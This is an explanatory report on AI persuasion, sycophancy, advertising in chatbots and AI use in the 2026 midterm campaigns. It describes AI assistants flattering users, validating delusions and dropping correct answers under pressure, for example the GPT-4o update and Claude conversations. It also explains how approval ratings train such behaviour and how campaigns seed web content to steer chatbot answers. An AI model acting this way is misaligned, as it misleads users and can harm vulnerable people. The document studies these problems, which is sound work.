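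They also tested the condition on data. In one test, they generated 100 AI personas with differently worded instructions and compared their film ratings with the average human rating. The best weighted mixture had an error more than 70 per cent lower than that of the best single persona, while a simple average did worse than that persona. Mixtures of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model did. These tests show that a good mixture often exists, but not that competition between companies would produce it.

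Collina and colleagues simulated small markets with up to six AI systems. They represented the systems as tables of preferences, so no language model talked to anyone. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and usually gained a lot when a second AI joined the first.

Biases that cancel out don't guarantee accurate decisions if the rivals ignore each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal. The defendant is guilty with a probability of two-thirds. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor offers no evidence, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence produces evidence that points to innocence for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge then acquits half of the guilty, so a third of all verdicts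 are wrong, even though the lawyers' goals add up exactly to the judge's.

The theory also requires users to know how each AI behaves, interpret its messages correctly and act on them sensibly. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized" and admit that companies would struggle to calculate the equilibrium. They assume that each company fixes its AI's behaviour in advance and that all users want the same thing.

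### When people hear both sides

Two experiments had real people listen to opposing AI systems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. In both cases, participants could question the AI, which had access to relevant sources.

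The share of correct answers rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two advisers and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one. The change with one adviser was small overall because a lone adviser could do a lot of good or harm, depending on which side it argued. When it argued for a false answer to people who had started out right, only about half of them kept the right answer. When it argued for the truth to people who had started out wrong, three-quarters switched.

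In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a stronger model and less familiar topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single adviser made no clear difference. Even after a debate, people were wrong more than two times in five.

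These results matter for the tram vote because most persuasion experiments give people only one side. The results suggest that an opposing chatbot could both cancel the first one's effect and leave some voters better informed. But the experiments made this easy, because every question had a right answer, one adviser always defended it, and participants had to read both advisers. The advisers were also copies of the same model, whereas a richer campaign might have a better chatbot.

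### How rivals change the chance of detection

The theory and the simulations conflict less than their titles suggest. In El and Zou's simulations, the audience couldn't check anything, so persuaders lost nothing by being inaccurate. In Collina and colleagues' model, users understand each AI well enough that a company can lose influence by hiding something from them. Competition therefore helps when rivals have opposing biases and users can compare what they say, but fails when rivals share a bias or users can't tell which of them is accurate.

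The tram campaigns partly fit the helpful case, because the No campaign has a strong incentive to expose a false claim by the Yes campaign. This raises p, and may take fewer resources than a regulator would need. But a rival can only answer claims it knows about. It will soon see a leaflet with a false fare on it, but may never see the same claim made by a chatbot in thousands of private conversations. A correction also has to reach the voters who heard the claim, and it may not if most of them talk to only one side's chatbot.

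Some biases are common to both campaigns. If the Yes campaign wants trams and the No campaign wants to spend nothing, neither gains by telling voters about a cheap bus route that would make the tram unnecessary. Both might also gain by making voters angry. More competition between them wouldn't correct these biases, just as a new drug company would have no reason to recommend exercise.

A doctor who treats hundreds of patients can notice that one company's AI keeps recommending a drug that doesn't work. Before polling day, voters can't see whether long-range forecasts are right, so competition to persuade them would reward the more convincing forecast.

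A shared bias may be an even bigger problem among AI assistants. Rival companies all want users to come back, so if users prefer an assistant that agrees with them, every company has the same reason to make its assistant agreeable.

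## How competition for users shapes what assistants say

A resident who dislikes the tram plan might ask an AI assistant whether the line will ruin their street. If they enjoy hearing that their worries are justified and rate the answer highly, the company behind the assistant may end up training it to give more answers like that, even though neither campaign has paid the company to take its side.

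Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the evidence warrants. It includes praising a bad business plan, but also changing the substance of an answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed.

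A sycophantic assistant pushes each person further in the direction they already lean, whereas a campaign's chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction. Sycophancy could therefore make a population more divided and more certain without changing its average opinion.

### From ratings to behaviour

User approval can shape an assistant through post-training, in roughly four steps:

1. People compare two answers, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one.
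2. The company trains a preference model on these judgements, so that it can predict how much people would like a new answer. This is a kind of reward model, like the one that picked out persuasive replies in the British experiments.
3. The assistant writes answers to many prompts, and the preference model scores them.
4. Training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

An assistant can learn to flatter without anyone asking for it. If people rate agreeable answers slightly higher on average, the preference model learns the pattern and training passes it on to the assistant. People also tend to rate an answer right after reading it, usually before they could know whether the advice was good.

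Companies combine approval with other scores, such as accuracy and safety, and the weights affect which answers score highest. Suppose a frank answer to the resident scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores 0.82 and the flattering one 0.66, but at 60 per cent the frank answer scores 0.66 and the flattering one 0.78. With these invented numbers, the flattering answer scores higher once approval makes up more than about 43 per cent of the total.

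### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

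*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose this version. OpenAI gave several candidates to small groups of users and compared the results (A/B testing). Users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. But OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy before a launch, so the team had only its impressions to weigh against the good A/B test results, and the company released HH.

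Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

The test users liked a model that the public mocked within hours. One likely reason is that the test recorded what individuals did, and someone who is told their idea is brilliant may believe it. Once everybody had the model, people could see it praising everybody else's ideas too.

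In response to the complaints, OpenAI removed only the most obvious flattery. It went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the last two updates had been too sycophantic. The March version, which stayed in use for months, is probably the one that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found more persuasive and less accurate than its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Such cases can't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis.

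In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An attached memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

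The memo is unusually direct evidence that rivalry between companies, as well as the pursuit of approval, affects how they think about an assistant's personality. It doesn't show that OpenAI brought the flattery back. The company responded partly by letting users choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly", which leaves the decision to the people who enjoy the flattery.

### How agreement makes people certain

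Batista and Griffiths explain how a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a perfectly logical person without saying anything false. In their model, someone tells a chatbot their hypothesis, hoping for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would draw its next example from the world, but a sycophantic one draws it from what the hypothesis predicts, p(d | h*), where d is the example and h* is the user's hypothesis. The user doesn't know this and treats the example as a fair sample.

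Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a colleague wants to push them out of their job. They tell an assistant, which points to five incidents, such as a curt email and a missing invitation. Each is twice as likely if the colleague is hostile as if the colleague is not. The odds of hostility start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and each incident doubles them:

1.5 × 2⁵ = 48

Odds of 48 to 1 are a probability of about 98 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the study.) The calculation would be correct if the incidents were a fair sample of the colleague's behaviour. But the assistant picked them because they fit, and it could have found five such incidents for almost any colleague. They are therefore nearly worthless as evidence, and the person should still put the probability at about 60 per cent.

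This person isn't biased and doesn't want the suspicion to be true. Their only mistake is about where the examples came from.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a group of such people learns nothing on average. If 100 employees are in the same position, 60 might tell the assistant that their colleague is hostile and 40 that the colleague is harmless. After enough examples, each employee is almost sure of what they told the assistant, but the average belief that the colleague is hostile is still 60 per cent.

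To test the idea, they had 557 people play a guessing game with GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them in each of three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. After each of the first two rounds, the chatbot gave them a new sequence. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" will feel confirmed on seeing 8-10-12, but will learn from 2-8-14 that the guess is wrong. The table gives the results for four of the five versions of the chatbot, with confidence measured from 0 to 100.

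| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one told to confirm people's guesses, and people who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Of the participants who used a fifth version, told to praise their thinking, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

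A number puzzle makes this effect easy to produce. Most people's guesses were probably narrower than the real rule, so confirming examples couldn't expose the mistake, and nobody could get a counterexample from a friend or a newspaper. The difference in rule-finding between people shown confirming and contradicting sequences could also be chance, though the difference in confidence could not.

About 16 per cent of people in the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. This hints at the commercial problem, because people may be quicker to leave a chatbot that keeps proving them wrong, even when it teaches them more.

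### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. They rated how likely each one was to leave the user situationally disempowered, whether through false beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions at odds with the user's values. The possible ratings were none, mild, moderate and severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95 per cent of the AI ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

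Severe potential for distorting someone's picture of reality, the most common of the three kinds at that level, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

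In these conversations, Claude rarely invented facts but far more often endorsed what the user already suspected. Some users described being followed or watched, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". When they returned with a more elaborate story, Claude endorsed that too. This resembles the process Batista and Griffiths describe, except that the user often supplies the examples and the assistant vouches for them.

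These figures measure the risk of harm, not how often it occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted in a way that seemed at odds with their values. Some, for example, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chat to report that its advice went wrong.

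To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions with user ratings. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where people had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, and many of these users had expressed regret. Companies can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect harm that users notice, but users who mistake a false belief for an insight tend to give a thumbs-up.

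Training an assistant directly on such ratings would presumably produce more of this behaviour. Anthropic's preference model, which was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, didn't favour disempowering answers, as users apparently do, but it didn't screen them out either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to pick the best. The model picked disempowering answers about as often when it had more answers to choose from.

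Among the rated interactions, the share with moderate or severe potential also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was spread over months. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or perhaps, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people rated them for those mistakes, and personal conversations became a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

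### An experiment in which AI advice moderated choices

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to these worries. In the study, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in shares or whether to support an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For others, they first talked for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant or one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both assistants ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

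The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although they should have moved further apart if they had simply gone along with it. The average choice fell by 0.11 standard deviations among people leaning towards a higher number, such as a larger gift, and rose by 0.10 among those leaning lower. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its original size.

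Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent wrongly predicted that the assistant would push people's views further apart. The assistant also made people's answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

Sycophancy still had an effect. When the assistant was told to build confidence, 77 per cent of its arguments supported the user and the moderating effect almost disappeared, though it didn't move people's views further apart. It also made people surer of their choices than the ordinary assistant did, but apparently improved their accuracy less.

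Conlon and Schwardmann then looked for signs that the market was making assistants worse. They sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about two-thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, though this could be chance. At that rate, models would take ten years to become as sycophantic as the exaggerated version.

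Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. They more clearly preferred the newer model, GPT-5.2, to GPT-4o.

### How both can be true

An assistant that mostly agrees with someone can still change their mind, because people have usually thought of the arguments for their own side already. The employee in the earlier example is 60 per cent sure that a colleague is hostile, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the assistant mentions three signs of hostility and two of goodwill, roughly the mix in the experiment, and the employee had already taken two of the hostile signs into account, only one hostile sign is new. It doubles the odds, and each sign of goodwill halves them. The new odds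 are 1.5 × 2 ÷ 4, or 0.75 to 1. That is a probability of about 43 per cent, so the employee now thinks the colleague is more likely not to be hostile.

In Batista and Griffiths' model, the assistant offers only examples that confirm what the user already believes, so the user gets no evidence against it. The test is whether an assistant still mentions the other side. By that test, the ordinary assistants of early 2026 were useful advisers on common economic decisions in short conversations.

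The two kinds of study also measure different things, and an average over thousands of ordinary decisions is little evidence about rare disasters. Participants had about 5,000 conversations with Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant. At the rate found among Claude users, about four of those would have had severe potential for distorting reality, far too few to change the average. The true number was probably lower, because nobody in the experiment was talking about a failing marriage or a government plot, and a three-minute chat could not escalate over dozens of messages, as many of the worrying Claude conversations did. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage on subjects tied to people's identity or pride.

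Personal advice is also where people seem to want more agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three assistants. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

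This is consistent with the finding that people dislike extra sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable assistant with an even more agreeable one, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable assistant with two that didn't take the user's side. People may want a certain amount of agreement and find anything beyond it tiresome. Competition would then keep assistants near that level instead of making them ever more sycophantic. But the level people enjoy may not leave them with accurate beliefs, and they may want more agreement about a quarrel with a sister than about a choice between savings accounts.

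Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal topics with an assistant every other day. By the end, people with an agreeable assistant were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with a neutral assistant. They didn't spend less time with others or think more highly of themselves.

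These effects are small, but they concern the people best placed to correct a sycophantic assistant. A friend may say that the curt email meant nothing, but that helps less if the employee feels they have already talked the matter through. In another of the group's experiments, people felt this way after one conversation with the agreeable assistant. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two further experiments in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour, and more likely to say they would use the AI again.

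### Advertising in assistants

Advertising gives companies another reason to keep people talking. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten conversations as for a thousand, but a company that shows ads can sell more of them when users talk more. Advertising also brings in a third party, the advertiser, who wants the user to choose a particular product.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The Ukrainian news site Babel reported in *OpenAI почала тестувати рекламу в ChatGPT. Як це працюватиме* that labeled ads appear below the answers, and that only adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see them. People on the free plan can opt out, but then get fewer messages per day.

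ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. By the end of August it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion, but UDN's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, a report from Taiwan, explains that this figure was annualized from a single day's revenue, on Cyber Monday. Before the holiday period the rate was $2 billion, EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports. By then more than 100,000 advertisers in about 90 countries had used the service.

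Even so, Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites data showing that ads had reached only 43 per cent of eligible users in the United States. Between April and September, financial companies' share of American spending on ChatGPT ads rose from 2 to 13 per cent, which matters because a bad loan does more harm than a bad purchase of something like shoes.

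To choose an ad, an AI model reads the conversation and writes a search query for something the user might buy. The system finds matching ads, and an auction picks the winner. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives OpenAI's own example. A user asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products, and the model searches for hiking shoes, though the user never connected the two. If the user has turned on personalisation, the model also considers past conversations, except for sensitive information. Advertisers see only overall results, not the conversations.

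OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers. The system that picks ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This separation is a meaningful protection against a hotel chain buying a mention in an answer about hotels, but it doesn't stop a company from influencing answers more subtly, by training its assistant to prolong conversations because longer ones earn more money.

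Users can recognise a labelled ad fairly easily, but a paid slant inside an answer would be much harder to notice. People in the contests with debaters were poor at spotting false claims, and a biased product recommendation might not contain any.

Two newer products give sellers a more direct role in the conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of "Sponsored Agents". Clicking on an ad opens a chat with an AI agent that speaks for the advertiser. The user knows who is paying, but in the election experiments, chatbots shifted people's views even when people knew the chatbots' purpose.

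The other product is Dots, OpenAI's always-on assistant, which can make suggestions unprompted and buy things for its user. OpenAI opened it to all Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026. It has no ads, and OpenAI says it doesn't use what a Dot learns about someone to target ads elsewhere. But Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company has left open the possibility of adding ads to Dots. As an assistant gets better at anticipating what people need, sellers would pay more for a place among its suggestions, and users would lose more if sellers could buy one.

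Competition can also reward restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that made fun of ads in chatbots. In one, a therapist interrupts a session to promote a dating site. Daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of 225,000 in mid-February, and daily use grew by 11 per cent after the game, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. Any commercial with an audience that large might have had the same effect. Customers can also easily check the difference Anthropic advertised, because they can see whether an assistant shows ads. But a user who is told that their idea is excellent can't easily tell whether the assistant would have said the same about the opposite idea.

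## What has happened outside the laboratory

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, candidates used AI to hold text conversations with voters, and consultants sold ways to influence what chatbots said about candidates. The text conversations reached too few people to change many votes. Far more voters asked ChatGPT and similar assistants questions, and it is much harder to tell how much the answers swayed them.

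### AI text conversations in the midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, had chatbots text voters. Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people hadn't agreed to. He called using the chatbots probably the most complicated decision of the campaign. He said the campaign wanted people to feel "seen and listened to", and the chatbots were another tool for that.

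A person usually writes and sends the first text, and an AI chatbot takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Convos, one of the firms selling the service, tells campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its models learn only from the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, Deseret News (2026) reports. The chatbots also record what voters care about, which campaigns use to shape later messages. Some campaigns wanted the chatbots mainly as a way to listen to voters.

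These conversations differ from the ones in the experiments. The AI that beat champion debaters wrote replies of nearly 300 words and lost its lead when researchers limited it to about fifty. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, says the era of the long political text is over. If the chatbots' replies are as short as their opening messages, campaigns have given up much of what made AI persuasive to get people to answer.

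The business is small but growing. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many. The Hindustan Times reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a similar company called Daisychain. According to KERA News, another firm, Vector Political, said in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations that year.

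Campaigns spent far more on airing advertisements with AI-generated content. The Hindustan Times counts at least 220 and puts the spending at more than $137 million, while Tadepalli puts it at $187 million or more. Republicans accounted for about nine-tenths. One advertisement showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, wearing a dress and singing about transgender children. But a video can't answer a viewer's objections, so these advertisements are little evidence of the conversational ability that the experiments measured.

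### Copying rivals or buying a cheap tool

In the tram referendum, each campaign rents a chatbot because it fears the other will. The midterms offer only weak evidence of that kind of pressure. Parsi explained the decision without mentioning what the Republican opponent was doing, and many other uses of AI would have made sense without an opponent. Saikat Chakrabarti, who ran unsuccessfully for the House in California, had three staff members use AI to write replacements for nearly all the software the campaign would otherwise have paid for. In a survey by their trade association, 83 per cent of political consultants said they regularly use AI, and much of that use is probably for work of this kind.

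The difference in AI adoption between the parties is also evidence against the idea that campaigns simply copy their rivals. Vendors and strategists told KERA News that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, thinks this is because Democrats worry more about AI's environmental footprint and its effect on unions. Those worries should have mattered less if every campaign felt it had to match its rivals. But Parsi and Abdul El-Sayed are Democrats who adopted AI anyway, and one election may be too short a time for the rest to follow.

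Vendors say their clients prefer to keep quiet about the chatbots. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that candidates don't want to share their "secret sauce" and that nobody knows how the public will react. This suggests that candidates see the chatbots as an advantage over rivals but fear a penalty from voters. Such a penalty would slow a race to the bottom, but voters can only punish a campaign for using a chatbot if they know about it, and only a few states require campaigns to tell them.

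Secrecy also makes it harder for campaigns to copy each other, but vendors may still spread the practice by telling each candidate what others have gained from it. They have an interest in making the technology sound indispensable, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism.

Some companies refused to offer generative AI for communicating with voters. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, doesn't think using it this way is ethical. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, partly because a chatbot might give out false information in a candidate's voice. Campaigns could still get the service from Convos or Vector.

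A test for competitive pressure would compare when the two sides in many races first used a chatbot. If campaigns tended to adopt one soon after their opponent did, and sooner than similar campaigns elsewhere, that would be good evidence of such pressure. Without that comparison, the midterms look mostly like the ordinary adoption of a cheap tool, with some signs of rivalry.

### How far the texts reached

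Vector's figures make it possible to estimate how much AI texting could have changed opinion. Between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent of its texts led to a conversation. In the British policy experiments, AI shifted people's agreement by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation. If Vector had 30,000 conversations and sent each text to a different person, and the conversations worked as well as those in the laboratory, the average effect across everyone it texted would be

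30,000 / 2,500,000 × 12.9 ≈ 0.15 points.

At the 1.9 points that remained up to ten months later, the average is 0.02 points.

If Vector instead texted each person three times, it reached about 830,000 people and talked to 3.6 per cent of them, which would make the average immediate effect 0.46 points. But the calculation probably overstates the effect in other ways. The experiments paid people to stay in the conversation, while a voter can stop replying at any time, and some of those who replied to a campaign presumably supported it already.

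Opinions about candidates are also harder to shift than opinions about policy. In the experiment before the 2024 presidential election, a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot raised support for Harris by 2.1 percentage points. At that rate, 30,000 conversations would yield about 630 votes, spread over every race in which Vector had a client. That could decide a very close race, but only if most of the conversations were with voters in that race.

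A "conversation" could be anything from a single reply to a long discussion. Santalucia told KERA News that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to Vector's texts, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.5 to 2 per cent of everyone texted, which fits the 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. So the 20,000 to 30,000 conversations were probably fairly long, and shorter exchanges may have added a little to the total effect.

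Offering money doesn't seem to help much. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese account of a news feature in the journal Science, describes a test in which Yale researchers showed 8,000 Facebook users an advertisement offering a token payment for chatting about politics with an AI. Of those users, 73 (0.9 per cent) exchanged at least two rounds of messages. That is close to Vector's rate, although the method was quite different.

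Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, concludes that being persuasive is the "easy" part, and that getting someone's attention or shifting a view they already hold is harder. Simon cites an estimate that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot's words cost almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to reach voters, so the saving is useful but limited to a quarter to a half.

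Campaigns could send many more texts. The Arizona Republic's *Politicians love texts. Arizona voters?* (2026) reports that Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, and that Kamala Harris's campaign sent up to 3.5 million an hour at busy times in 2024. At that rate, the campaign could have sent Vector's 2.5 million texts in less than an hour. If AI had been used for all 15 billion texts and 1.2 per cent had still led to a conversation, there would have been about 180 million conversations.

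The response rate would almost certainly fall long before that. Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told KERA News that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. A woman in Cleveland complained of up to five texts a day from senders she couldn't identify. AI did not cause this race to the bottom. Each extra text costs the sender almost nothing but makes people less willing to read texts from anyone. Bernard's *Political Texting System Leaves Consent Unverified* quotes the Texas strategist Kelton Morgan, who compares political texts to robocalls: "They are horribly ineffective, but they're so cheap." In this case the race protects voters from chatbots, because people who get so many texts have learned not to answer them.

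### When voters start the conversation

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going through the midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He listed every race, explained his political principles and asked how the candidates compared. No campaign had to find him or hold his attention. The 1.2 per cent limit measures how many people respond to a stranger, so it doesn't apply to conversations like this one, where the voter wanted to talk and trusted ChatGPT enough to ask.

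Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship estimates that about 25 per cent of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. A study for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm suggests less use, estimating that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. At that rate, a quarter of the electorate, or about 60 million people, would need nearly two years to ask one question each, so either one of the figures is badly wrong or they count different things.

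If 25 per cent is right, assistants that argued for one side as effectively as the laboratory chatbots would shift average opinion by about 3.2 points, more than twenty times the estimate for Vector's texts. Even a slant that moved each user by one point would shift the average by 0.25 points. These figures assume that all the assistants lean the same way, and there is no sign that they did in 2026. ChatGPT told Johnson it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote, and OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias.

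An assistant that tells people what they want to hear would also have little effect on the overall result, since it would push voters in opposite directions. Johnson noticed this tendency, calling ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who led the number-puzzle study of sycophancy, told NPR that knowing about the tendency isn't enough to protect people from it. In the experiment on everyday decisions, though, ordinary assistants moderated people's views. It is unclear from Johnson's evening with ChatGPT whether it reinforced or weakened his leanings.

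Several voters NPR interviewed relied on chatbots mainly for local races, because they could find so little news about those contests. Journalists and well-funded opponents are also least likely to notice an error in these races. Tyler Black, a software executive in Nashville, often checks one chatbot's answer against another's. That may catch a claim that one model made up, but it won't help if both draw on the same misleading website.

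### Influencing the answers

When someone asks about a current election, a chatbot often searches the web and summarises what it finds. Anyone who can influence the search results can therefore influence the answer. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting websites to rank highly in search results.

Reuters obtained a proposal that shows how it could work in a campaign. A Texas firm called Visigent wrote it for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The plan was roughly this:

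1. Publish hundreds of policy pages in a form that chatbots can easily use.
2. Pay for articles on well-regarded websites that chatbots already cite, and produce material for YouTube and Reddit.
3. Ask the major chatbots political questions and track how they answer.
4. Keep changing the material until the answers reflect the candidate's platform.

The top success fee was $200,000 for what the firm called a "category win". Visigent's chief executive said political clients pay from $5,000 a month, or up to $50,000 with paid placements. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the proposal does not show that the campaign bought the service.

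The language of rivalry is much stronger here than in texting. According to the proposal, the campaign had to compete to be "the recommendation inside the AI answer". This is a sales pitch, but the rivalry also has a structural cause. Two campaigns can text the same voter, whereas only one candidate can come first when someone asks an AI who is best on housing.

Some of this competition makes voters better informed. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns have begun to replace brief policy statements with far more detailed ones so that chatbots will pick them up. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who discovered that chatbots had no record of the race. He arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the election reference site would list the contest.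 Helping his opponents made sense because the omission hurt all the candidates.

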